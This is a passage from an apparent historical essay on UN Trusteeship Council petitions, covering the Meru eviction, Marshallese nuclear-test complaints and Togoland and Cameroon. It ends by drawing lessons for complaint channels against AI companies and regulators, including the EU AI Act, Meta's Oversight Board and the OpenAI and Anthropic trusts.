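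According to the same letter, Japhet also told the committee that 64 people had died from the eviction, although the petitioners had mentioned only one death to the Council in the summer. The letter's author rejected the charge of brutality. The rise from one to 64 is a good reason for caution, but neither the Council nor the committee asked for a local investigation, which might have settled the question.

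Britain's representative, Mathieson, said that Japhet and Seaton had answered carefully and that their answers were "largely accurate". He then blamed the dispute on the "stubborn conservatism" of a small group with a sentimental attachment to poor land. The committee voted 32 to 17, with 3 abstentions, for a draft that invited Britain to return the land to the Meru immediately, compensate them and suspend any plan that required forcible evictions.

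### Two drafts, no resolution

The draft went to the full General Assembly on 21 December 1952, where it needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It received 28 votes in favour and 20 against, with 10 abstentions. With 48 votes cast, it needed 32 in favour, and the United Nations' *Plenary Meeting* (1952) shows that the president declared it lost. The committee's vote of 32 to 17 would also have been one vote short of two-thirds.

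Before the vote, Selwyn Lloyd of Britain said that his government would not carry out the draft and had no legal duty to do so. He argued that governments often had to take private land for the public good, with fair compensation. He cited the Gold Coast, where African ministers had forced farmers to cut down diseased cocoa trees. Guatemala's representative, Mendoza, accepted that governments could expropriate land, but objected that Britain had done so without a court order. He also said that giving the land to thirteen Europeans could look like racial segregation, even if Britain had not intended it.

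Mendoza's objection about the courts was serious. Japhet had told the committee that the special law of 1951 left judges unable to intervene, so the Meru had no local remedy to use before petitioning the UN. Lloyd's cocoa example also differed importantly from the Meru case, because the ministers destroyed diseased trees to protect other farmers' crops, whereas the Tanganyika government moved one group of farmers so that another could use their land.

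Seven governments, including New Zealand, Sweden and Uruguay, offered a milder text. It would have repeated the Council's regrets and its call for generous compensation, and suggested an experimental farm in the disputed area to train the Meru in modern cattle-raising. Sweden's representative, Skottsberg-Ahman, thought a resolution Britain would ignore could do more harm than good. Mendoza preferred no resolution to a weak one because he thought a weak one would endorse the eviction and make later action harder.

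Members voted separately, 27 to 19, for the paragraph that, judging from Skottsberg-Ahman's description, was about compensation, again short of two-thirds. All 19 governments that voted against it had just voted for returning the land. According to the letter from Tanganyika, the Assembly rejected both drafts and so made no recommendation.

Mendoza's strategy was reasonable, but it did not work. Japhet appealed to the Trusteeship Council again on 9 July 1953. He said the Meru would accept no compensation or alternative scheme, and asked the Council what he should tell his people. The Council voted 6 to none, with 4 abstentions, only to take note of his statement. The milder text could not have got the land back either, but it would have committed Britain to reporting to the Assembly on what it had done.

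### What became of the Meru's land

By August 1953 the Meru had not recovered the two farms. Only 21 of the 312 to 350 families had moved directly to Kingori, and most of the others had gone to live in the crowded tribal area. One Meru had claimed compensation.

In another petition that year, the Meru Citizens' Union complained that officials had destroyed coffee trees and banana plants along the boundary of a settler's farm. The colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, answered in Hansard (1953) that the settler had owned the land for more than thirty years and was taking squatters to court.

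The Meru did gain more control over their own government. The chief who had accepted the land scheme resigned late in 1952, and a committee of eighteen began work on a new constitution. The Meru Citizens' Union nominated sixteen of its members. On 25 July 1953 the Meru elected a chief by secret ballot for the first time. The letter described these reforms as an "antidote" to the bitterness over the eviction. The UN hearings may have sped up the reforms, because Lloyd told the Assembly just before the vote that Tanganyika's government had invited the Meru to talks on more democratic local government.

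*The Citizen*'s *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics* credits the UN with a resolution in favour of the Meru that Britain did not honour. This is wrong if it refers to the demand for the land, because that passed only in committee. The article also describes how Kirilo went on to work with leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, an early political organisation. An extract from a book by the historian Thomas Spear, on nTZ's *Meru Land Case* page, says the case "rang the death knell for colonialism" in the territory. That is a large claim for one dispute ten years before independence, but the case did give Tanganyika's politicians a grievance that people far from Mount Meru could understand.

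### The Marshallese petition of April 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, part of the Pacific Islands territory. The test, code-named Bravo, spread radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls. On 20 April eleven members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between its sessions and a hundred other citizens petitioned the UN. They offered to collect more signatures, but said a ship would need about three months to visit all the islands.

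The signatories of the *Petition from the Marshallese People* (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, 1954) included a district judge, a medical practitioner, a senior clerk in the administration and Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools. They did not oppose American rule, calling the administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory", but they complained about the tests. People on Rongelap and Utirik had burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts, and nobody could promise that they would fully recover.

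The Marshallese were also losing their islands. The United States had moved the people of Bikini and Eniwetok for nuclear tests, and it was now keeping the people of Rongelap and Utirik on Kwajalein for an unknown period. The petitioners described land as "the very life of the people", more than a place to grow food or bury the dead.

They asked the United States to stop all the tests immediately. If it judged them absolutely necessary and could not hold them elsewhere, they had four further requests:

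- move people and their valuable possessions to a safe distance before each explosion;
- teach the inhabitants safety measures, since the people of Rongelap had not known to avoid drinking water contaminated by fallout;
- set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and other property that people had to leave;
- train local medical workers to detect and avoid the dangers.

This was a practical way to write a petition, because even a government that refused to stop testing could grant the other requests. But the fallback requests also gave the Council an easier choice than calling for an end to the tests, and the petitioners did not say who should decide whether the tests were necessary.

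### The American reply and three rival drafts

The Secretary-General sent the petition to the United States on 5 May, four weeks before the Council's session opened. Under the two-month rule, the petition could have waited until the next session. On 2 June the United States told the Council it had no objection to a discussion, according to *Islanders' Petition On H-Bomb*, a newspaper report. The territory's High Commissioner, Frank Midkiff, came to New York to answer questions, and Heine also attended.

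The United States played down how long the injuries would last. A State Department position paper said that the fallout had "harmfully but temporarily" affected some inhabitants, though it was far too early to know that the effects were temporary. Some islanders developed thyroid disease years later, which supported the petitioners' doubts about a complete recovery. New Zealand's representative, Munro, told the Council that his government accepted an American assurance to do everything possible for the islanders' present and future well-being.

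In response to the Marshallese petition, the Soviet Union wanted the Council to call on the United States to stop testing hydrogen bombs in the territory. India wanted no more tests until the International Court of Justice had advised on whether they were legal, according to Hansard (1954). Belgium, France and Britain would let the tests continue, with precautions. Gerig, the American official who had questioned Olympio in 1947, lists the votes in a memorandum in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

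| Draft | Standing Committee: for, against, abstaining | Council: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: stop the tests | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 9, 2 |
| India, main paragraphs: wait for the Court | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 7, 3 |
| India, shortened version | No separate vote | 3, 7, 2 |
| Belgium, France and Britain: continue with precautions | 3, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |

The Standing Committee's three administering states supported their own draft, but India, Syria and the Soviet Union opposed it, and the committee adopted nothing. In the Council, all six administering states voted for that draft, including the United States, which was the subject of the complaint. China, El Salvador and Haiti also voted for it. The United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954) dates the resolution to 15 July.

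This resolution let the United States keep testing if it considered this necessary "in the interests of world peace and security", according to the Press' *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954). The Australian Associated Press' *United Nations Approve U.S. Atom Experiments in Marshall Islands* adds that the Council asked for precautions. The sponsors thus answered the question the petitioners had left open, and let the government testing the weapons decide whether the tests were necessary.

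India's draft would have been the fairest response. The Council had no means of judging whether nuclear tests were compatible with a duty to protect the inhabitants, and the Court could have advised it on the law. The tests endangered the petitioners' health, and a later opinion could not have undone the harm from another accident. This outweighed the objection that a pause might have lasted many months in the middle of an arms race.

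### The petition of 1956 and what followed

The islanders tried again when a visiting mission came to Majuro on 8 March 1956. Officials had told them to expect more tests soon. According to a United Nations record, the committee of the Marshallese Congress told the mission that it still held its position of April 1954. The mission gave a copy of the communication to the acting High Commissioner and sent it to New York.

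The Council took up the tests within three weeks. India's representative, Krishna Menon, led an attempt to prohibit them. He said earlier explosions had raised the radioactivity of the sea by 10 per cent. On 29 March the Council overrode India and the Soviet Union and approved the tests on the condition that the United States take "all necessary safeguards", according to the *Item from the News Ticker* (1956).

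The United States continued testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958. It let the people of Rongelap return home in 1957, and American doctors examined them regularly for decades afterwards. Compensation came long after the Council had dealt with the petitions. Congress voted $950,000 for Rongelap in 1964, and a settlement negotiated with the Marshall Islands government, which included a $150 million fund for the effects of the tests, took effect in 1986.

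### What strategic status changed

The Marshallese petition went through the usual procedure even though the islands were a strategic area. The United States also still had its duties to the inhabitants, because Article 83 of the Charter applies the basic aims of trusteeship to the people of strategic areas too.

The difference was that the Meru could go to the General Assembly after the Trusteeship Council disappointed them, and they did. The Marshallese would have had to go to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

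According to Gerig, India planned to get around this by asking the General Assembly to refer the legality of the tests to the International Court of Justice. The Assembly may request legal opinions on any question, so the plan did not depend on its having supervisory powers over the islands. The State Department took the possibility seriously enough to begin its own legal study. It also told its delegation to support any Assembly draft similar to the Council's resolution.

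However, the United States and its allies won the vote of July 1954 in the Trusteeship Council with the help of three states that administered no territory, so the veto did not decide the result. In an ordinary trust territory the petitioners would probably have lost the same vote, but they could then have appealed to the Assembly.

### The three petitions compared

| | Western Samoa | Meru | Marshall Islands |
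|---|---|---|---|
| Who petitioned | 106 chiefs and representatives, through the government | The Meru Citizens' Union | 11 members of a congress committee and 100 other citizens |
| Main request | Self-government, with New Zealand as protector | No eviction, then the return of the land | An end to nuclear tests, or else precautions and compensation |
| Government's response | Asked the Council to investigate | Defended the scheme and refused to return the land | Accepted a discussion and promised care, but kept the right to test |
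| Trusteeship Council's decision | Unanimous vote in 1947 to send a mission | Regret and a call for compensation in 1952, by 8 to 1 with 2 abstentions | Tests could continue with precautions: 9 to 3 in 1954, and a similar decision in 1956 |
| General Assembly's decision | Approved the trusteeship agreement before anyone examined the petition | Draft to return the land failed in 1952, with 28 for and 20 against | No authority to supervise the strategic area |
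| What changed | A Council of State under a 1947 act, and independence in 1962 | No land returned by August 1953, but an elected chief | Tests until 1958, with the main compensation in 1964 and 1986 |

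## Why petitions rarely brought a remedy

Nobody seems to have counted how many petitions changed the petitioner's situation or the law or policy they complained about. The claim that remedies were rare is based on the many resolutions in which the Council asked nothing of the government, and on how little even the best-known petitions achieved. Remedies may have been somewhat more common than the resolutions suggest, because a government could settle a matter before the Council decided anything, as with the talks over Nauru's phosphate.

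The usual explanations are about the Council's legal powers, voting, evidence and workload, and the politics of its members. Several of these applied to every petition, so they can help explain why remedies were rare, but not why New Zealand gave the Samoans a share in government while Britain kept the Meru off their land.

### The Council could only recommend

No UN body could order an administering authority to act on a petition. Lauterpacht (1955), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, explained that an authority had to govern in accordance with the Charter and its trusteeship agreement but did not have to follow any particular recommendation. He also thought this was sensible, because the authority was responsible for the inhabitants' welfare, while a UN body might lack time or expert advice and fail to foresee the effects of its proposals.

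Governments openly used their freedom to refuse recommendations. Lauterpacht gives four examples, all involving general recommendations rather than answers to petitions. Britain refused to treat Tanganyika's tribal structure as an obstacle to progress, saying that most people were strongly attached to it. New Zealand would not impose universal suffrage on Western Samoa against local custom. The other two refusals concerned the investment of Nauru's royalties and a head tax in the Pacific Islands.

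Even so, he thought a recommendation created a legal obligation, though a "rudimentary, elastic and imperfect" one. The government had to consider it in good faith and give reasons if it refused. In December 1950 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report what governments had done about each resolution, or why they had done nothing. Britain accepted in January 1952 that the UN was entitled to know its decisions.

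Because the Council's recommendations were not binding, Britain could announce in advance that it would not return the Meru's land. But the Samoans did much better under the same law, and binding powers would not have helped the many petitions on which the Council recommended nothing. The law left the decision to the government the petitioners were complaining about, so the outcome depended on what made that government willing to act.

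### Half the seats

The administering states held half the Council's seats, and a request failed if the vote was tied, so they could block a petitioner by voting together. In mid-1955 a man from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him. According to the United Nations study, his request failed on a 6 to 6 vote.

However, tied votes decided few of the best-known cases. Some states without territories voted with the administering states to let the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands continue and to leave petitions from the French Cameroons unexamined in 1959. The even split may have done more harm before the voting, by encouraging members to write resolutions mild enough to pass. That effect is hard to measure because the records don't include the stronger drafts that members decided not to propose.

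A tie could also defeat an administering authority. In July 1956 France asked the Council to send observers to a referendum in French Togoland. The request failed by 7 votes to 7 (Heise 2021, *United Nations Colonial Complicity in Decolonization Referenda*), and France held the referendum anyway, without observers. Equal voting therefore still left petitioners at a disadvantage, because a government that lost a vote could act alone and they could not.

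Petitioners had a more sympathetic audience in the General Assembly than in the Trusteeship Council, but the different balance of votes there could lead to stronger criticism of a government and not necessarily to a remedy. Britain would have kept the Meru's land even if the Assembly had passed the draft resolution in their favour.

The backgrounds of the representatives who voted also mattered. Distler and Heise, who study secessionist conflicts in former trust territories, list several who had been senior colonial officials. Sir Alan Burns, who questioned Olympio about the Dagomba in 1947, had earlier governed the Gold Coast and, with it, British Togoland. Ryckmans had been governor-general of the Belgian Congo. These men knew how colonial administrations worked, but they were also used to seeing complaints from the government's side. This did not settle every case, and Ryckmans served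 on the mission that recommended more self-government for Samoa.

### The government's version of events

The government that petitioners complained about usually supplied the main evidence and could refuse an outside inquiry. Under rule 97 of the United Nations rules of 1947, the Council could hold special investigations only "in agreement with the Administering Authority". The United Nations study of the Council's work in 1955 and 1956 reports no special missions under this rule.

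Early in 1955, for example, France used its position to limit how the Council would study the two Togolands. The Assembly had asked for a special mission there, and El Salvador, India and Syria proposed combining it with the regular visit. France objected that Article 87 of the Charter allowed only periodic visits, and said it would accept the study only if the regular mission carried it out as part of its normal work. The sponsors rewrote their draft, and the Council adopted it by 11 votes to none, with 1 abstention.

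France's reading of the Charter was doubtful because Article 87 also allows "other actions" that conform to the trusteeship agreements. But France could have refused under rule 97 in any case. When the mission's report reached the Council, France said it was not directly concerned, although the report also contained conclusions about French Togoland.

Access to evidence helps explain why some petitions did better than others. New Zealand invited a mission to Samoa, and France's own admission led to the criticism in Abessolo's case. Nobody from the UN investigated the deaths that the Meru blamed on their eviction, or the killing of Edmond Owono in the French Cameroons. The government's willingness to reveal the facts was probably decisive in complaints about what officials had done to a particular person.

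Evidence mattered less when the dispute was about policy. The United States accepted that fallout had harmed the Marshallese, and Britain's representative accepted most of what the Meru witnesses said, yet neither the Marshallese nor the Meru got what they mainly wanted.

### Volume and delay

The Council's workload was spread very unevenly across the territories. By August 1956, according to the United Nations study, it had disposed of 704 specific petitions from Somaliland and 703 from the French Cameroons, together more than half the total. Only 8 had come from Western Samoa. The Samoan leaders also had the advantage of petitioning before a backlog built up, when the Council could spare three people for an eight-week mission.

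Delay hurt petitioners most when the government could change the situation in the meantime. Britain cleared the Meru's farms before the Council considered their petition, so the Meru had to ask it to reverse the eviction rather than prevent it. Governments also caused some of the delay, as France did when it sent its observations late.

The Council's answers were no fuller after 1962, when it no longer had a backlog of petitions. A quick decision did not guarantee a remedy either. In 1954, the Council decided on the Marshallese petition about nuclear tests less than three months after it was written, and allowed the tests to continue.

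The number of petitions also made it easier to dismiss them. Burns remarked that writing petitions to the Council had become "a national sport in tropical Africa" (quoted in the article *Defending Empire at the United Nations*).

### Alliances and the cost of a remedy

Britain, France and Belgium coordinated their defence of colonial rule at the UN. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* describes this mainly in the committee on colonies outside the trusteeship system, where the three governments argued that subject peoples in independent countries often lived in worse conditions than people in the colonies. They had a similar reason to cooperate in the Trusteeship Council, since a strong resolution against one of them could become a precedent against the others.

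The Cold War most clearly affected the Marshallese petition, because a vote to stop the tests would have weakened an American weapons programme during an arms race. The Cold War explains much less about the Meru case, which was a dispute over farmland.

In Togoland, British and French plans for their empires mattered more than petitions. According to Heise, Britain wanted its part of Togoland to stay in the Commonwealth by joining the Gold Coast, while France wanted to keep the other part in the French Union. In November 1955 the British and French colonial ministers, Alan Lennox-Boyd and Pierre-Henri Teitgen, agreed to hold separate votes in each territory. Teitgen wanted an assurance that the question in British Togoland would not refer to French Togoland, even indirectly. France planned to announce its own vote only after the British one, so that the UN would not treat them as one question.

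The 1955 visiting mission proposed dividing British Togoland into four areas and letting the majority in each decide its future. Teitgen opposed this as "balkanization". The UN instead accepted the result of the vote across the whole territory, although in 1961 it accepted separate results for the north and south of the British Cameroons.

How much a remedy required the government to give up best explains the differences between these cases. New Zealand was already considering reforms, so the Samoans were asking it to take them further and faster. The Marshallese asked the United States to give up a test site, and the Togoland movement asked France to give up a territory. By contrast, France could reprimand the officials responsible for Abessolo's early imprisonment while giving up almost nothing.

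Explaining a refusal by what the government stood to lose can become circular, because it is easy to assume that a government had much to lose from any remedy it refused. The explanation is more convincing when records from before the decision show what the government wanted, as they do for Samoa and Togoland. It fits the Meru case less well. The two farms made up less than a twentieth of the planned ranching block, so Britain may have worried less about losing the land than about letting one group opt out of the scheme.

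### Warnings of danger in Togoland

In his 2024 book, Heise explains the failure of the Togoland petitions differently. He argues that the movement won international attention by warning of insecurity, but that "colonial distortion" eventually silenced its warnings. He uses the concept of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat to justify measures that would otherwise be hard to get accepted.

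The Conversation's *Ghana's secessionist conflict has its genesis in colonialism* describes how Britain and France warned that a vote for the Ewe would set off similar demands wherever colonial powers had drawn arbitrary borders. Anti-colonial governments replied that ignoring the Ewe was the real danger to peace. After the 1956 plebiscite, supporters of unification asked the UN to revise the result or consider the districts separately, and warned of "serious unrest" or an "ultimate war". The UN refused. On this account, it had come to see separation as a threat to building new states rather than as a form of self-determination.

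This helps explain how a movement could have so many hearings and still fail, since delegates could hear the petitioners out and still treat their demand as too dangerous to grant. But the argument does not show that most people in the two Togolands wanted unification. Many northerners had good reasons to oppose it, and the petitioners never proved otherwise. Heise has no doubt that the 1956 plebiscite was democratic and largely free of manipulation. He objects to the choice that voters were offered and to the separate votes, a more modest claim that the British and French papers support well.

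### Why Togoland and Cameroon diverged

France governed both French Togoland and the French Cameroons, and petitioners from both faced the same Council and the same rules, so law, voting and procedure cannot explain a difference between the two territories. Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise attribute the difference to the greater room for political action in Togoland, and add that timing affected which movements won international recognition.

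A petition could do little for a movement that the government administering its territory was fighting. French officials obstructed Olympio's party, but it survived to contest an election in 1958. In Cameroon, by contrast, France banned the UPC and fought it, and the Franco-Cameroonian Commission found that French repressive violence there continued after independence.

The original cause of the difference is less clear. The ban followed violent clashes, so the movements' conduct may have mattered as well as French policy. French Togoland also bordered the Gold Coast, whose approaching independence worried France.

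Terretta looks at what the petitioners hoped to achieve. Activists in the African trust territories read the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together with the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreements, and argued that self-determination was a human right. They worked with the International League for the Rights of Man to use human rights as a legal strategy against the governments that ruled them. Klose (2014), in an overview of research on human rights and decolonisation, notes the importance Terretta gives to the Cameroons and to the activists' Western supporters.

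The Cameroonian activists' strategy fit the UN's principles better than its petition procedure. A claim that a whole people had a right to self-determination raised a general problem, so the Council would not normally answer it separately. The Council could give a separate answer to a claim about one person's arrest, but only while France was willing to comment. Once the Council stopped examining their petitions, the activists had good reason to become disillusioned with the UN.

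Petitioners did not necessarily lose faith in human rights. Terretta finds that in Cameroon human rights remained closely tied to demands for revolutionary reform in the first decade after independence. But in Tanzania, where activists had worked with the same organisation as those in Cameroon, human rights lost their connection with the politics of liberation.

### What petitioners gained without a remedy

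Petitioning could be worthwhile even when the Council changed nothing, because it forced governments to defend themselves in public. Some officials disliked this. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* quotes a French colonial administrator who complained in 1950 that France was both judge and defendant before the UN "tribunal". The Meru lost their land, but Britain had to explain the eviction to the Council, the Assembly and its own Parliament.

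Petitions also helped movements to organise. Letter-writing campaigns gave local branches work they could do without money or a lawyer, and visiting missions gave them a reason to hold rallies. Terretta describes the tens of thousands of petitions from the African territories as the largest collection sent to any single institution during decolonisation. Skinner (2007) notes that three visiting missions investigated complaints about the Togoland border, and that scholars still use the resulting documents, although the governments did not resolve the complaints.

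A hearing could even upset a government's plans. Heise describes a "Most Secret" plan to join British Togoland to the Gold Coast without a plebiscite by persuading the UN with "a broadside of petitions" in favour of the union. Somebody stole the document from the office of Kwame Nkrumah, the Gold Coast's leader, and it reached Antor, who revealed it to the General Assembly in 1953. In Heise's view, the disclosure ensured that the UN would not accept the union without a vote. Antor's side lost the vote that followed.

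The plan is also good evidence that officials took petitions seriously. They would hardly have considered organising their own campaign if they had thought petitions had no influence.

A movement could rely too heavily on the UN. Olympio's party complained that France was rigging elections and boycotted those for representative bodies from 1951 to 1955. According to Heise, the boycott left the seats to its pro-French rivals and cost it credibility at the UN. A draft speech for Burns in 1952 said of the unificationists, "Instead of appealing to the people they appeal to the United Nations." The criticism was unfair if the elections were rigged, but without seats in the assembly, the party found it harder to prove that it spoke for the territory.

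### Petitions and the general course of decolonisation

A trust territory's independence is poor evidence that its petitions worked. The Gold Coast, a colony with no right to petition the UN, became independent in 1957, three years before French Togoland. Better evidence would be a change that came soon after a petition and matched what the petitioners asked for, or one that neighbouring colonies did not get. Private papers are especially useful, because officials had little reason to exaggerate a petition's influence when they wrote to each other.

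The most persuasive case is the 1958 election in French Togoland, which Heise traces to the disputed 1956 referendum. The petitioners' earlier complaints about rigged elections were one reason Council members refused to send observers to the referendum. They might have agreed if France had revised its outdated electoral list. Olympio's side boycotted the vote, France won easily, and France then asked the UN to end the trusteeship. The Assembly instead sent a mission, which called for new elections with universal suffrage and UN supervision. Olympio's party won them, to general surprise, and he led the country to independence in 1960.

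Petitions were only one cause of this result. The war in Algeria and the Suez crisis had made the Council's members suspicious of France, and some also said the Council had too little time and no authority from the Assembly to supervise the vote. Still, France's ordinary African colonies had no comparable UN-supervised election. Trusteeship made UN supervision possible, and the petitions gave the UN a reason to insist on it. The election brought the petitioners to power but did not reunite Togoland.

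The evidence is weaker elsewhere. New Zealand had already planned reforms, so it is hard to say how much the Samoan petition added, and the link between the Meru's elected chief and the UN hearings rests mainly on timing. The State Department's internal legal study shows that the Marshallese petition worried American officials, but they did not stop the tests. The 1986 compensation settlement was negotiated with a Marshallese government that had not existed in 1954, so it probably owed little to the petition.

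## What the record suggests for complaints about those who control AI

An AI steward is a company, foundation, state or international body that controls advanced AI and says it does so for the benefit of others. OpenAI used the language of trusteeship in its 2018 charter, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have a growing say in electing its board.

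Governments are taking on the role too. Under the MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Someone harmed by an approved model could therefore have a complaint against the company, the government or both.

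Most people affected by these decisions did not choose who makes them, and an AI company, like an administering authority, holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. The comparison should go no further, because companies do not govern anyone, and the League's idea that some peoples could not yet "stand by themselves" would be a bad basis for any claim to control AI.

### Trusteeship as a proposal for technology

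Law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties like those a doctor or lawyer owes. Users have to trust these companies and cannot see what happens to their information. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when the company treats users badly. The administering authorities had a similar conflict. The United States, for example, was responsible for the Marshallese and also for the weapons it tested on their islands. Balkin's proposal would protect only users, but an AI system can also harm people who have never used it.

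UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in *Our Common Agenda* (2021) that governments turn the idle Trusteeship Council into a forum to act on behalf of future generations. He did not propose that it hear complaints about AI.

None of these works applies the history of petitions to how people might complain about AI. The questions below are a new inference from that history and rest on an analogy between two very different kinds of power.

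### Eight questions about a complaint channel

1. Who may complain? The channel should be open to people who never used the product and to organisations that write for them. The Trusteeship Council did well here, because it took petitions from anyone.
2. Who sorts the complaints? A steward that sorts complaints about itself can put the awkward ones in a class that gets no answer. Complainants need a way to challenge the sorting.
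3. Must the steward answer? A deadline achieves little unless the deciding body can go ahead without the answer. When the Council would not do so, France and Britain could stop an examination by staying silent.
4. May the complainant reply? The reply has to come before the decision, when it can still correct a false or incomplete account.
5. Who finds the facts? The deciding body needs its own access to records, test results and staff, without asking the steward's permission each time.
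6. Who decides? The steward should not be able to appoint the decision-makers alone, or hold half their votes.
7. Does the decision bind? If it is only advice, the steward should at least have to give public reasons for refusing it, by a fixed date.
8. Is retaliation prevented? Where a case can proceed without the complainant's name, the steward should not receive it. Where it cannot, reprisals should carry a penalty.

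Access to the facts matters most when the parties disagree about what happened to one person. A binding decision matters most when a remedy would be expensive, since a steward may correct a small mistake voluntarily but is unlikely to withdraw a profitable model because an adviser suggested it.

### Four channels in December 2026

The table applies the questions to two working complaint systems, two bodies meant to hold AI companies to their missions, and one American bill. The last column is based on the assumption that injured people would bring claims under the bill in the ordinary courts.

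| Question | EU AI Act, Article 85 | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Meta's users, after appealing to Meta | Outsiders have no right to | Third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions |
| Who sorts? | The national authority | The board | No set procedure | A judge, who can dismiss weak claims |
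| Must the steward answer? | If the authority asks | Yes, in the cases the board selects | No | Yes, or it may lose by default |
| May the complainant reply? | No right to | Can make a statement, but has no right to answer Meta's | No | Yes |
| Who finds the facts? | The authority, which can demand documents | The board, largely from Meta | No set procedure | Both sides, with court orders for documents |
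| Who decides? | The authority | A panel of board members | The directors or trustees, if they choose to | A judge or jury |
| Does the decision bind? | Yes, but the complainant may not get one | Yes on the post, no on policy | No duty to decide a complaint | Yes, after any appeals |
| Is retaliation prevented? | Protection for workers who report breaches | The board can omit names, but Meta knows them | No protection for outsiders | Courts can punish witness intimidation |

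### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 of the EU AI Act has let any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it does not have to decide the complaint or tell the complainant the outcome.

The AI Act's provision for complaints is weaker than the one in the EU's data protection law, which was already in force when the EU wrote the Act. Under the data protection law, a regulator must inform a complainant of the progress or outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not.

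The company has more rights than the complainant. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, it normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority acts against it. The regulation gives the complainant no equivalent right. This imbalance resembles the Charter's provision for "consultation with the administering authority". But the authority can demand documents from the company and order it to correct or withdraw a product, powers the Trusteeship Council never had over governments.

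Finding the right office may still be difficult. Each member state is supposed to name a single point of contact, but *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists only five that had done so when it appeared: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had submitted names that still needed final national approval.

Article 85 is also poorly suited to complaints about the largest AI companies, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 89 gives a specific right to complain to that office about these makers, but only to companies that build the models into their own products. Members of the public can write to the office, but the article gives them no such right.

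Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* instead gives individuals a right to an explanation. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and for the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, but excluding those for critical infrastructure.

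The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the system, not on the company that made the model. A bank or employer may know very little about why a model produced a particular score, so its explanation could be honest but leave out the most important part.

The Act's dates may also make Article 86 harder to use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, the amended Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, with no later date for Articles 85 and 86. But the sections that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and set out duties for them apply only from 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86. The better answer is that people can already use it because it refers to the list in Annex III, which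 already exists, but a court may have to settle the point. Meanwhile, deployers do not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, and people who don't know that a system was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. A user who has already appealed to Meta can ask the board to take the case, and the board chooses which cases to hear.

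According to the first annual report of Meta's Oversight Board, users sent it more than a million appeals between October 2020 and the end of 2021. The board published 20 decisions in 2021, 14 of which overturned Meta's. As with the Nauru phosphate talks, a count of formal decisions misses some of the remedies, because Meta also decided that it had been wrong in 51 of the 130 cases on the board's shortlist.

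Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. This resembles the Council's division between specific complaints and general problems, except that Meta agreed in advance to obey rulings on specific complaints.

Advice can still change a company's policy. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board upheld the company's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, but called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent and recommended labels. Although the complainant had lost, Meta announced two months later that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. Labels cost Meta little, so the case does not show that it would follow advice to give up a profitable product.

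In another case from 2024, a user reported an AI-generated nude image on Instagram that resembled a public figure in India. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal as well. Meta removed the image only after the user appealed to the board and the board took up the case.

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful model for deciding individual complaints, but it covers only a small part of what Meta does with AI. Its charter concerns content on Meta's platforms, so a person who objects to how Meta trained a model, or to the decision to release it, cannot get a binding ruling from the board.

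### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have more power over their companies than the Oversight Board has over Meta. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation, a non-profit, has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds the models. Anthropic said in 2023 that its trustees would gain, in stages, the right to elect a majority of its directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

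Neither company's account of these arrangements describes a way for outsiders to complain. Anyone can send a letter, but no rule requires the foundation's directors or the trustees to read it, reply to it or ask the company for an answer. Outsiders are therefore formally worse off than the inhabitants of a trust territory, whose specific complaints the Council normally examined.

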